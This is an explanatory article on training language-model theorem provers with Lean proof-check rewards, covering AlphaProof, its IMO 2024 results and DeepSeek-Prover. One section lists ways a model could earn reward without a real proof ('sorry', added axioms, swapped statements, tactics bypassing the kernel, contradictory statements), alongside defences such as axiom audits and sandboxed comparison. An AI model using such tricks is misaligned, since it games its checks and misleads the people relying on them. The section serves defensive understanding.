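# Reinforcement learning from formal proof rewards: AlphaProof, DeepSeek-Prover and what they show

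## What is a machine-checked proof, and how does it become a reward?

Reinforcement learning from formal proof rewards trains language models to do mathematics. The model writes a proof in a formal language, a program checks the proof line by line, and the training procedure rewards the model only when the program accepts it. Google DeepMind used this method to train AlphaProof, which attempted the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its DeepSeek-Prover models. Other rewards for mathematics usually compare a final answer with an answer key, so a model can earn them by reaching the right number through bad reasoning or luck. A proof check covers every step, which seems to make the reward very hard to fake, though that depends on exactly what the program checks.

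The programs in question are proof assistants: people write mathematical statements and proofs in them, and the program checks the proofs mechanically. Rocq, Isabelle and Metamath are examples. Most of the systems that learn from proof rewards use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started in 2014. ZIB (2024), the Zuse Institute Berlin, introduces Lean to beginners with the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. A slightly shorter version of its proof looks like this:

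```lean
import Mathlib

theorem even_add_even (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hb
  use s + t
  rw [hs, ht]
  ring
```

Everything between `theorem` and `:=` is the formal statement. It introduces two integers, a and b, gives the names `ha` and `hb` to the assumptions that they are even, and claims that a + b is even. The lines after `by` are tactics, commands that each perform one step of the proof. Lean's library defines an even number as one of the form r + r, so the first two tactics extract an s with a = s + s and a t with b = t + t. The third supplies s + t as half of a + b, which leaves an equation to prove. `rw` then replaces a with s + s and b with t + t, and `ring` proves the resulting equation by algebra. After each line, Lean displays the available assumptions and the remaining goals, which together form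 the tactic state.

Lean accepts this proof without complaint. If the author deletes the last line, Lean reports an error, because one goal is still open. A third version replaces all five tactics with one word:

```lean
theorem even_add_even' (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  sorry
```

The keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Mathlib's manual page *Control flow* explains that mathematicians use it to sketch a long argument and fill the gaps later. Lean accepts the file but warns that the declaration uses `sorry`. In sample checker output from the documentation of Axiom Math, a company that builds tools for Lean, the list of errors is empty and the `sorry` appears only under warnings. A training script that checks only for errors would therefore give full reward to a model that wrote only `sorry` in place of a proof.

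### From source text to verdict

Lean processes the text above in several stages before it accepts or rejects the proof, as the Lean manual's chapter *Elaboration and Compilation* describes. Lean first parses the characters into a syntax tree. It then translates the tree into a much simpler core language, a step called elaboration. Elaboration fills in what the author left implicit and runs the tactics. Its output is a proof term, a single expression in the core language that contains the whole argument.

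In this core language, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term of that type. The lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* illustrate this with modus ponens, the rule that Q follows from P and "P implies Q". A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, so the proof of modus ponens, `fun f p => f p`, just applies that function to the proof of P. To check a proof, a computer checks that the term has the right type, which is a routine task.

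The kernel, the small core of Lean that decides whether a proof is valid, receives only the finished term and never the tactics that produced it. Tactics can be elaborate, experimental or buggy, but if `ring` produced a faulty term, the kernel would reject it. Lean's developers conclude that bugs in tactics do not threaten Lean's soundness. The same holds for a language model, which can produce its text by any means, because the check does not depend on where the text came from.

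In the last stage, a script outside Lean starts Lean, reads its messages and passes a number to the training procedure. The people who build the prover write this script themselves. *MerLean-Prover* (2026), which describes a system that repeatedly calls a language model to write Lean proofs, counts a problem as solved only if the file builds cleanly, the theorem still has its original statement, and the proof passes an axiom audit.

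An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three: `propext` makes equivalent propositions equal, `Quot.sound` concerns quotients, and `Classical.choice` is a form of the axiom of choice. Anyone can add more, and Lean cannot check whether an added axiom is consistent with the rest. The *Axioms* chapter of the Lean manual declares the proposition False as an axiom and then proves in one line that 2 equals 5. The kernel correctly accepts this proof because the conclusion follows from the axiom. The command `#print axioms` helps catch such proofs by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, including those inherited from other theorems. It also reveals any use of `sorry`, which Lean implements as an axiom called `sorryAx`. Lean's own warning about `sorry` appears only at the declaration that contains it, so a theorem that cites an unproved lemma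 gets no warning.

Most proofs build on existing definitions and results. The first line of the example imports Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, which supplied both the definition of "even" and the `ring` tactic. Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, reported that in August 2026 the library had 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them automatically generated, from 770 contributors. For a model that writes Lean, familiarity with the library therefore matters about as much as mathematical ability. The theorem on even numbers already follows from a lemma in Mathlib, and ZIB's tutorial shows a search command that finds a one-line proof using that lemma.

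### From verdict to training

The training procedure uses the proof checker's verdicts to adjust the model's weights. First, the model receives a formal statement and writes several candidate proofs. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, Xin, Ren and colleagues (2025) give each candidate a reward of 1 if Lean verifies it and 0 if not, so even a hundred-line proof with a mistake only in its last line gets 0.

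Expert iteration is the simplest way to use these rewards. The trainers keep the proofs that pass the checker, fine-tune the model on them so that it writes similar ones more often, and then sample new proofs from the improved model. After each round, the model should be able to prove some theorems that the previous one could not.

The alternative is a policy-gradient update, which adjusts the weights directly in proportion to the reward. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, give the basic formula:

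$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(R_i - b\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s)\right]$$

Here s is the theorem, the a's are the N sampled proofs, R is the reward of each, and π is the probability that the model, with weights θ, assigns to a proof. The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make that proof more likely. It is multiplied by the reward minus a baseline b, which sets how far to move the weights and whether to make the proof more or less likely. Suppose the model writes eight proofs, Lean accepts two, and the baseline is the average reward of 0.25. The difference is then +0.75 for each accepted proof and −0.25 for each rejected one. GRPO, the algorithm that Xin and colleagues use, also scores each proof against its group. If all eight proofs fail or all eight succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns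 nothing from the theorem, so the trainers need theorems that the model can prove some of the time.

The two methods are similar when the baseline is zero, because rejected proofs then drop out of the formula and training only makes accepted proofs more likely, as fine-tuning on them does. A positive baseline also makes rejected proofs less likely. Expert iteration has the advantage that it can train on proofs found by a long search, which the model would almost never produce in a single attempt.

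### Step by step, or all at once

Provers differ in how often they run Lean while writing a proof. In step-by-step search, the model reads the current tactic state and proposes one tactic. Lean runs the tactic and returns the new state. Several tactics may look promising at each state, so the attempts form a tree, and a search algorithm decides which branch to extend. A common rule is to extend the branch whose tactics the model rated most probable.

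In whole-proof generation, the model writes the entire proof and Lean checks it once. This is much simpler to run at scale, and it lets the model plan the argument as a whole. But the model has to track the tactic state without seeing it, and an early mistake about that state can spoil the rest of the proof.

Xin and colleagues give an example of such a proof failing, on a competition problem about the sum of an equation's roots. Their model factored the equation correctly, split the proof into two cases, and closed each case with `linarith`, a linear arithmetic tactic that requires ordered numbers. Lean returned an error because the formal statement was about complex numbers, which don't have the required order. The proof passed with a different tactic in those two places. Xin and colleagues also combined the two styles. When a proof fails, their search keeps the part before the first error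 and has the model continue from there, with the actual tactic state included in its input.

Most of these ideas come from earlier systems, which the current ones now outperform. In 2020 Polu and Sutskever at OpenAI built GPT-f, a language model that proposed proof steps inside a tree search, and Xin and colleagues also credit that work for expert iteration. OpenAI applied expert iteration to Lean in 2022. That year Lample and colleagues published HyperTree Proof Search, a Monte-Carlo tree search for Lean. It accounted for tactics that split a goal into several subgoals, all of which need proofs, and it alternated search and training as DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero did. Other groups had already tried reinforcement learning on older proof assistants, commonly with the same reward of 1 for a finished proof and 0 otherwise.

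### Counting successes

Because Lean picks out the correct proof from any number of wrong ones, a prover can afford to fail often. The usual measure reflects this. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 27% with 32 attempts and nearly 100% with 1,024. A model that fails nearly every attempt can therefore have a high pass@k. But the formula applies to one problem at a time, and a benchmark average doesn't show how successes are spread across problems. A model that always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others also has an average success rate of 1%, but its pass@32 is only 1%.

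Scores therefore mean little without the sampling budget used to get them. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports solving 93 problems on the benchmark PutnamBench at pass@2048, all with complete proofs written from scratch. It compares this with 86 for Goedel-Prover-V2, another open prover, at pass@184. But Goedel-Prover-V2 also corrected its own failed attempts, so k does not count the same thing in the two results.

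*MiniF2F* (2021), one of two benchmarks that recur throughout this literature, collects olympiad-level statements in the languages of several proof assistants. Its Lean 4 version has 488 problems, 244 for validation and 244 for testing, according to *Compile to Compress* (2026). The problems come from high-school competitions such as the American AMC and AIME and the International Mathematical Olympiad. Geometry and combinatorics are underrepresented because they are hard to express in some of the proof assistants. By October 2025, *Ax-Prover* (2025) was calling the benchmark saturated.

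PutnamBench is harder, drawing on the William Lowell Putnam Competition, which sets North American undergraduates twelve problems a year in fields from linear algebra to probability. Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *PutnamBench* with 640 theorems, which they formalised by hand in Lean 4 and Isabelle, and some of them also in Coq (now called Rocq). The provers they tested solved only a handful. By January 2026 the Lean part had grown to 672 problems, and one system had solved 668 of them, according to the leaderboard reproduced in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026). Logical Intelligence claims in *Aleph prover* that the same system had solved all 672 as of August 25, 2026, at an average cost of about 74 dollars per problem. That is the company's own figure, but PutnamBench clearly no longer distinguishes between the strongest systems.

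### Where a proof reward could fail

Reward hacking means earning the reward in a way that defeats its purpose, which here is to get a proof of the theorem somebody had in mind. A model could earn the reward without such a proof if the kernel, the software around it, or the formal statement is wrong.

A faulty kernel could accept an invalid proof. The main defence is that the kernel is small and its rules are public, so other people can write independent checkers that recheck the same proof term. Such checkers exist in Rust and in Lean itself. An invalid proof would pass them all only if they shared a bug or Lean's logic were flawed.

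The software around the kernel is larger and gives a model more ways to earn reward without proving the theorem. For example, a script that ignores warnings rewards proofs that contain `sorry`. A model could also declare the theorem as an axiom, or replace the statement with an easier one of the same name, and a script that checks only for a clean build would reward both. Tactics are programs that run during elaboration, so they can also alter files or add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it through the kernel. *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics, tells the models it tests not to change the statements, introduce axioms or bypass the check, but enforcing those rules requires a separate mechanism.

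In their manual's chapter on validating proofs, Lean's developers distinguish honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead. They put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class. For the riskiest uses, including "unaligned AI", they recommend a tool called comparator. A trusted person first writes the statement in a separate file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports the proof term. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the term proves exactly the trusted statement and replays it through Lean's kernel, an independent checker or both. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems verifies submissions this way. This process is much more thorough than searching for error messages, but it still relies on the sandbox and comparator's own code.

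None of this helps if the trusted statement is itself wrong. Suppose someone wants to pose the theorem that an odd number plus an even number is odd, and mistypes one letter:

```lean
theorem odd_add_even (a b : ℤ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Even a) :
    Odd (a + b)
```

Both assumptions are now about a, and they contradict each other because no integer is both odd and even. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a model can prove the theorem without reasoning about a + b. The kernel and every independent checker will accept the proof, and the axiom audit will find no problems, because the proof is valid. But the statement it proves is misformalised, meaning that it does not match the original problem. A reader can spot the slip in a line this short, but errors are much harder to find in a statement that rests on dozens of library definitions, and training sets contain far more statements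 than anyone will read. Lean's manual accordingly separates the question "does the theorem have a valid proof", which can be answered mechanically, from "what does the theorem statement mean", which cannot.

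## How did AlphaProof learn to prove theorems, and what did it solve at the 2024 Olympiad?

Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024, after it solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Most of the details came out in November 2025, when Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) published *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* in *Nature*. They describe AlphaProof as an agent inspired by AlphaZero, the earlier DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. AlphaProof's training set held about 80 million formal statements.

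AlphaZero's neural network takes in a board position, suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A tree search uses these suggestions to look many moves ahead. The network then trains on what the search found, which makes the next search better. AlphaProof runs the same loop in Lean. The position is the tactic state, a move is a tactic, and the game ends when no goals are left to prove.

### The network and the tree search

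The network is a transformer with 3 billion parameters, according to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues. Its encoder reads the tactic state and its decoder generates tactics. The network also estimates how far the state is from a finished proof, as probabilities over 64 ranges.

Training had three stages. The network first learned from 300 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), and then from 300,000 pairs from Mathlib. Each pair was a tactic state and the tactic that the library's proof used there. This second stage took 500 updates of 4,096 examples each, or about seven passes through the pairs. Reinforcement learning then ran for a million updates of the same size. A tenth of the examples in those updates still came from Mathlib's human-written proofs, and the rest came from AlphaProof's own searches.

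A search starts from the theorem and runs hundreds or thousands of simulations. Each simulation follows promising tactics down the tree until it reaches a state that the search has not yet expanded. The network proposes six tactics for that state, and Lean runs them. The search discards the tactics that fail and adds the new tactic states produced by the others to the tree. It then uses the network's estimate to update the values of the tactics along the path back to the theorem.

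To decide which tactic to follow at a state s, AlphaZero picks the tactic a with the highest score:

$$Q(s,a) + c(s)\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}, \qquad c(s) = c_{\text{init}} + \ln\frac{1+N(s)+c_{\text{base}}}{c_{\text{base}}}$$

Q is the average value that earlier simulations found after this tactic. P is the prior, the probability that the network gave the tactic before any search. N(s) counts visits to the state, and N(s,a) counts how often the search chose this tactic there. The second term therefore grows for tactics that the search has rarely chosen. AlphaProof sets the same two constants to 0.001 and 3,200. These values make c(s) about 0.03 after 100 visits and 0.69 after 3,200, so the search relies mostly on its value estimates at first and gives more weight to rarely chosen tactics later.

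AlphaProof also applies a temperature of 200 to the prior. If temperature has its usual meaning here, the search raises each probability to the power 1/200, which makes them nearly equal. A tactic to which the network assigns a thousand times the probability of another would get a prior only 3.5% larger. The network's probabilities would then matter mainly in determining which six tactics it proposes.

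The choice of six tactics is therefore important. A program can list the few dozen legal moves in a chess position, but a tactic can be almost any piece of text, including long expressions that the prover has to invent, so all six proposals may be useless. AlphaProof addresses this with progressive sampling, which draws more tactics from the network at states that the search visits often. In the standard version of this rule, the number of batches grows as C·N^α, where N is the number of visits. With AlphaProof's settings of C = 0.01 and α = 0.6, a state would need roughly 2,000 visits before it got a second batch.

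### Goals that split, and what a step costs

Some tactics, such as induction, split one goal into several that must all be proved. To prove a claim for every natural number by induction, the prover must show that it holds for 0 and that it holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n. When choosing between tactics, however, the prover needs only one to succeed. An ordinary game tree has no way to represent the requirement that every goal be proved.

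AlphaProof adds a special node for these splits. *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by the co-author Julian Schrittwieser, calls it a product node and explains that it passes back the value of its hardest subproof. Boulay, Moulin and Chai show in their course slides *Alphaproof and the IMO* that each tactic in the proof tree earns a reward of −1. The value of a state is therefore minus the number of steps left to finish the proof, counted along the longest branch.

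Suppose one tactic splits a goal into two subgoals, and the network predicts they will take 3 and 20 more steps. The search counts the longer subgoal plus one step for the split, so the tactic's value is −21. A second tactic leaves a single goal predicted to take 15 steps, so its value is −16 and the search favors it. If the search averaged the two subgoals, the split would score better, and an easy subgoal could even offset an impossible one. The settings include a value discount of 0.99, which would convert −21 and −16 to scores of about 0.81 and 0.85 for the formula above.

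This reward differs from the one DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 uses, where any accepted proof earns 1 regardless of length. AlphaProof has a reason to finish in fewer tactics, though a long tactic costs no more than a short one. One of the published proofs shows what that can lead to. Problem 2 of the 2020 Olympiad takes real numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 with sum 1 and asks for a proof that

$$(a+2b+3c+4d)\,a^a b^b c^c d^d < 1$$

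AlphaProof's proof uses two tactics. The first applies Mathlib's inequality between weighted geometric and arithmetic means to show that the product of powers is at most a² + b² + c² + d². The second is `nlinarith`, which multiplies known inequalities together and looks for a combination that implies the goal. AlphaProof gave it hints, including formulas for cubes such as (a − b)³, and `nlinarith` did the remaining algebra. Most of the work was in choosing the right theorem and hints.

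### Eighty million statements

Reinforcement learning needs theorems to attempt but not their proofs, which matters because people have written far less formal mathematics than ordinary mathematical text. The AlphaProof team collected about a million problems in ordinary language and fine-tuned a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, to translate them into Lean. This produced about 80 million formal statements. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the same figure in its summary of the paper.

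That is around 80 formal statements per problem. Boulay and colleagues attribute the increase to syntactic and logical variations. There are usually several correct ways to write a problem in Lean. Google's *The formal-imo benchmark* gives the example of a question about twelve users who each have a score. A translator can introduce an unspecified type of users and assume it has twelve members, or number the users from 0 to 11. The two versions are equivalent, but they give a prover different tactic states and may require different lemmas.

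Many translations will also be wrong, but they can still be useful for training because AlphaProof can learn from proving a mistranslated statement or its negation. Jason Rute made this point in a thread on the Lean community's forum, Wieser (2024), *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, where he summarised a talk by David Silver, one of the paper's authors. AlphaProof's makers did check the translator on 50 past Olympiad problems and 50 from the Putnam competition.

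A component called the matchmaker selects which statements AlphaProof attempts and how much search each one gets. In half of the attempts, the goal is to disprove the statement by proving its negation. For example, to disprove a claim about all integers, AlphaProof has to find an integer for which the claim fails and prove that it fails. Without this option, AlphaProof would keep searching for proofs of false statements.

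The matchmaker also weights statements by their history. Hubert and colleagues give a weight of 1.0 to statements labelled "interesting", which presumably means new ones and those that AlphaProof proves only some of the time. Undecided statements get 0.1, fully proved ones get 0.001, and disproved ones get 0 and never come up again. If these weights set how often the matchmaker draws a statement, it draws an interesting one a thousand times as often as a fully proved one. As in GRPO, the model has nothing more to learn from a theorem it always proves.

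AlphaProof also increases its search budget for a statement after each failure. The budget starts at 250 simulations and grows by a factor of 1.17 each time, up to a limit of 16,000. It is about 1,200 simulations after ten failures and reaches the limit after 27. AlphaProof therefore runs long searches on a statement only after many shorter ones have failed.

This schedule gives some protection against bad translations. If a statement has contradictory assumptions, like the mistyped theorem about odd and even numbers, AlphaProof should soon prove it every time, and the matchmaker will then almost stop choosing it. False statements drop out of training once AlphaProof disproves them. But this protection works only in training, where losing any one statement matters little. A wrong translation of an Olympiad problem would have made even a valid proof worthless, and the team had people translate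 the contest problems.

### Training on a single problem

After this training, AlphaProof still failed on many hard problems. More search helps only if the network proposes the right tactic often enough for the search to find it. The network also learns little from a theorem that AlphaProof never proves, because the failed attempts yield no proof to train on.

Test-time reinforcement learning gets around this by training on similar problems. A language model first writes variants of the formal statement. AlphaProof then tries to prove or disprove them with its usual search, and trains the network on the proofs it finds. The improved network can solve variants that the old one could not, and those proofs become further training data. AlphaProof returns to the original statement with the specialised network, and the process continues until it finds a proof or the computing budget runs out.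 Hubert and colleagues used millions of variants for the hardest problems.

An invented example based on the 2020 inequality, which AlphaProof solved anyway, shows what a useful variant might look like. A simpler version has two variables, a ≥ b > 0 with a + b = 1, and asks for a proof that (a + 2b)·aᵃ·bᵇ < 1. The same inequality of means reduces it to (1 + b)(a² + b²) < 1. The left side equals 1 − b + 2b³, which is below 1 because b is at most 1/2. A prover that finds this argument has learned the idea it needs for four variables. Another variant might drop the condition a ≥ b. That version is false, since a = 0.1 and b = 0.9 give about 1.37, and disproving it shows that any proof must use the ordering.

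The settings for this phase favour quick attempts on many problems. Each variant starts with 125 simulations, half the number in main training, but the budget doubles after every failure and exceeds 16,000 after eight failures. A quarter of the training examples come from Mathlib and the main model's samples, compared with a tenth from Mathlib during main training. The larger share presumably preserves the network's general mathematical ability while it trains on one problem.

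The team measured the effect on formal-imo, a benchmark of past Olympiad problems, and on a test set from PutnamBench. The table gives Hubert and colleagues' results by subject. A TPU is Google's AI chip, and 500 TPU-days is the work of 500 such chips for one day.

| Subject | Search only, 2 TPU-minutes per problem | Search only, 12 TPU-hours | Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | Test-time training, 500 TPU-days |
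|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| IMO combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| IMO number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| Putnam algebra | 26.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% |
| Putnam analysis | 40.1% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
| Putnam geometry | 4.3% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| Putnam linear algebra | 16.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| Putnam number theory | 27.2% | 39.5% | 57.6% | 66.7% |

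Test-time training came with large gains in most subjects. Scores rose from 53.1% to 67.9% on Olympiad algebra and from 39.5% to 57.6% on Putnam number theory. But the runs with test-time training used at least 100 times as much compute as the longest search, and the table has no search-only result at 50 TPU-days, so some of the improvement might have come from searching longer.

A rough comparison suggests that test-time training did something search alone would not have done in some subjects. Raising search compute 360-fold, from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours, added 8 points in Olympiad algebra. Switching to test-time training then added 15, with a smaller increase in compute. Putnam linear algebra barely changed with longer search, then gained 11 points with test-time training. Olympiad number theory gained more from longer search (23 points) than from the switch to test-time training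 (9 points). Putnam geometry fell from 39.5% to 30.0% with longer search, then rose to 35% with test-time training. The 30% and 35% figures would fit a group of only 20 problems, in which case the drop is about two problems and may be chance.

Combinatorics was AlphaProof's weakest subject. The solve rate on combinatorics problems rose from 11% to 20% as the compute per problem increased by a factor of 360,000, from the smallest budget to the largest.

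The benchmarks are easier than the contest in one respect. In many Olympiad problems, the contestant must find something, such as every function with a certain property, and prove that the answer is complete. The statements in formal-imo already contain the answer, according to Google's notes on the benchmark, and so do the Putnam statements that AlphaProof proved. For example, one Putnam problem is to find the value of an integral, but the formal version already states that the integral equals 3π/8.

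Test-time training takes so much compute that some uses of AlphaProof leave it out. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for new mathematical discoveries, tested a slightly updated version of AlphaProof using only tree search. Later provers have surpassed AlphaProof's results on PutnamBench.

### The 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems, worth seven points each, for the best mathematicians of school age. In 2024 the organisers gave the problems to Google DeepMind, which attempted them with two systems. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports these results:

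| Problem | Subject | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | algebra | solved by AlphaProof | 7 |
| 2 | number theory | solved by AlphaProof | 7 |
| 3 | combinatorics | unsolved | 0 |
| 4 | geometry | solved by AlphaGeometry 2 | 7 |
| 5 | combinatorics | unsolved | 0 |
| 6 | algebra | solved by AlphaProof | 7 |

The total of 28 out of 42 was a silver-medal score, one point short of gold, which 58 of the 609 human contestants won. Only five contestants solved Problem 6, the hardest of the contest. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, and Joseph Myers, chair of the problem selection committee, marked the solutions by the Olympiad's rules.

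AlphaProof scored 21 of the 28 points, and the other seven came from AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system that uses its own formal language for geometry instead of Lean. In AlphaGeometry 2, a language model suggests extra points and lines, and a symbolic engine deduces what follows from them. For Problem 4, it added a point E that created several pairs of similar triangles, and it solved the problem 19 seconds after receiving the formal statement.

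Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, while Google DeepMind says that its systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. The quick one seems to have been the geometry problem, which would mean that AlphaProof exceeded the human limit on all three of its own. When the result was announced, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, asked on the forum whether a system could claim a silver medal if one problem took it three days. He added that the students would also have solved far more with that much time. The score therefore shows which problems AlphaProof could solve, but gives little indication of how it would rank under contest conditions.

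People also did part of the work. Experts translated all six problems into formal languages by hand. Three of the problems that the systems solved asked for an answer as well as a proof, and there the translators left the answer blank. Problem 1, for instance, asks for all real numbers α such that

$$\lfloor \alpha \rfloor + \lfloor 2\alpha \rfloor + \dots + \lfloor n\alpha \rfloor$$

is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where the brackets mean rounding down. Eric Wieser, a member of the AlphaProof team, confirmed that AlphaProof received this condition with an empty place for the solution set. He mentioned some further tricks in the Lean code that stopped it from filling the gap with something that would change the type of the equation.

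The team asked another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, for hundreds of candidate answers and let it run Python code to experiment, according to a passage from the paper quoted by a reader in Wieser (2025), *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*. The correct answer was among the candidates for every problem that needed one. AlphaProof then had to find out which candidate it could prove, and its practice in disproving statements helped. In Problem 1, the guess "all integers" fails because α = 1 and n = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2. Every even integer works, because if α = 2k, the sum is k·n(n + 1), which is always a multiple of n. The difficult part is to show that no other number works, which AlphaProof proved.

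This arrangement satisfied Buzzard, who wrote that he would otherwise have torn the claim to shreds. It also means that several systems and people share credit for the result. Experts wrote the formal statements, one language model guessed the answers, another wrote the variants, and AlphaProof found the proofs.

Problem 5 also required an answer, and Gemini's candidates included the correct one, so AlphaProof failed at the proof. In the problem, a snail has to cross a board with hidden monsters, and the task is to find a strategy that always works within a certain number of attempts. Some participants in the forum thread expected combinatorics to suit a computer, since a program can simulate a game and try small cases. Wieser replied that simulation can suggest a strategy but proves nothing unless it covers every possible move by the opponent.

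The formal language adds to the difficulty. Combinatorics problems often describe a situation in a few plain sentences, but both the situation and the argument about it can take a lot of Lean to express. Myers later formalised complete solutions to both unsolved problems. The one for Problem 5, submitted in November 2024, was longer than any Olympiad solution in Mathlib's archive at the time, and the one for Problem 3, submitted a month later, was longer still. AlphaProof also scored low on combinatorics problems in formal-imo, which suggests that its failure on these two problems was not bad luck.

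### What mathematicians made of the proofs

Google DeepMind published the three proofs on the day of the announcement, and Lean users began reading them at once. The team's Lean experts had added comments because the proofs were hard to follow without them. Floris van Doorn, a Lean user, called the proofs incredibly ugly and was amazed that they worked. AlphaProof began the proof for Problem 2 with an induction on the number 12, which it wrote as (10)+2, before introducing any variables. The whole argument takes place in the base case, and the induction step is trivial because its goal is the same as its hypothesis.

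The way AlphaProof counts steps may explain why such detours remain in its proofs. A pointless split adds one step, and the trivial second branch adds nothing more because the value depends only on the hardest branch. Under a discount of 0.99, the detour would lower the score by only about 1%, which does little to discourage it. In the same thread, Kevin Lacker compared this to AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, which played careless moves when it was already winning because a small victory counted as much as a large one.

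Yet the same proofs contain good ideas. One of the Putnam problems in the supplement is about a function f that satisfies

$$f(x) + f\!\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{x}\right) = \arctan x$$

for every x except 0, and asks for the integral of f from 0 to 1. AlphaProof's first tactic does nothing useful. Its second replaces f(x) with half of

$$\arctan x - \arctan\!\left(1-\tfrac1x\right) + \arctan\!\left(1-\frac{1}{1-\frac1x}\right)$$

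The key to the problem is that applying the map from x to 1 − 1/x three times gives back x. The given equation therefore produces three equations in three unknown values of f, and adding the first and third and subtracting the second leaves 2f(x). The rest of the proof is long, and much of it deals with whether various functions can be integrated, which a human solution would settle in a line or two.

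Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, thought the strange syntax showed that AlphaProof had learned more by playing against Lean than by reading human proofs. The training figures support that view. Morrison also worried that future AI systems and human mathematicians might not be able to understand each other. Neither the kernel nor AlphaProof's reward requires a proof to be readable.

The proofs also depend on the software they were written for. In November 2025 Timothy Chow copied one of the Putnam proofs from the supplement into a current version of Lean and got an error, because a tactic it used, `field_simp`, had changed. Wieser pointed him to the versions of Lean and Mathlib that the team had used. The mathematics was still correct, but a proof script relies on tactics, which are programs that keep changing. AlphaProof's proofs are probably fragile because they pack a lot into each tactic.

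AlphaProof's makers acknowledge that it needed people to translate the Olympiad problems into formal language, and Hubert and colleagues write that the result took several days of computation. Google DeepMind (2025) repeated both points when it presented a later model that read and answered Olympiad problems in ordinary language. According to Nature Asia, the *Nature* paper leaves other kinds of difficult problems to future work.

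Outside mathematicians disagreed about how far AlphaProof was from research mathematics. Buzzard argued in 2024 that a small, well-known set of techniques is enough to solve any Olympiad problem, while research has no such list. He said the interesting conjectures in his own field could not yet even be stated in Lean. Gowers was more hopeful, and told the *New York Times* that a useful research tool was probably not far away. Morrison suggested a modest use. Someone working on a large theorem often thinks of a smaller claim that would help if true, and a machine that could sometimes confirm it would save a lot of time, even if nobody could read the proof. Luigi Massacci replied that Google's computers could do much more in an hour than a mathematician's laptop, and that a confirmation is less useful if it takes many years to arrive.

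## How do DeepSeek-Prover and other open provers learn from a pass-or-fail check?

DeepSeek-Prover is a series of language models that write proofs in Lean. DeepSeek released three versions between May 2024 and April 2025, and because the models are public, other groups have built their own provers on them. These models usually write a whole proof before Lean checks it, whereas AlphaProof proposes one tactic at a time. Their main reward is a single pass-or-fail result for the whole proof, and much of the work on open provers since 2024 has gone into learning more from that result.

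### Expert iteration on translated problems

The first version of DeepSeek-Prover used expert iteration, which trains only on proofs that pass the check. This required many theorems, so Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover*, collected 869,659 problems from online exercises, exams and competitions, mostly in algebra and number theory. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on mathematical text. It was poor at translating problems into Lean, so they first fine-tuned it on Mathlib statements paired with GPT-4's translations into ordinary language.

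Many translations were too easy or made no sense. The model graded each one from "excellent" to "poor", and the team discarded the two lowest grades. To filter out statements with contradictory assumptions, the team also replaced each statement's conclusion with False and had the model try to prove it. One translation assumed that every complex number z satisfies z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1, and then asked for the value of an angle. The number 1 violates this assumption, so the model could prove False in one line. This filter should also catch the mistyped theorem about an integer that is both odd and even. But it works only when the model finds the contradiction, and it misses statements that are consistent but wrong.

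The filters left 712,073 statements, and the team estimated that at least 20% of them were still incorrect. They therefore ran two searches for each statement, one for a proof and one for a proof of its negation, and stopped both as soon as either succeeded. They also added the proofs of negations to the training data, since a bad translation can still yield a correct theorem this way. The team fine-tuned the model on everything it had proved and repeated the process until the gains became marginal. By the end they had 8 million formal statements with proofs.

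The resulting model solved 46.3% of the miniF2F test problems with 64 attempts each, compared with 23.0% for GPT-4. Allowing about a thousand times as many attempts (65,536) raised the model's score only to 50.0%.

### Turning one bit into an update

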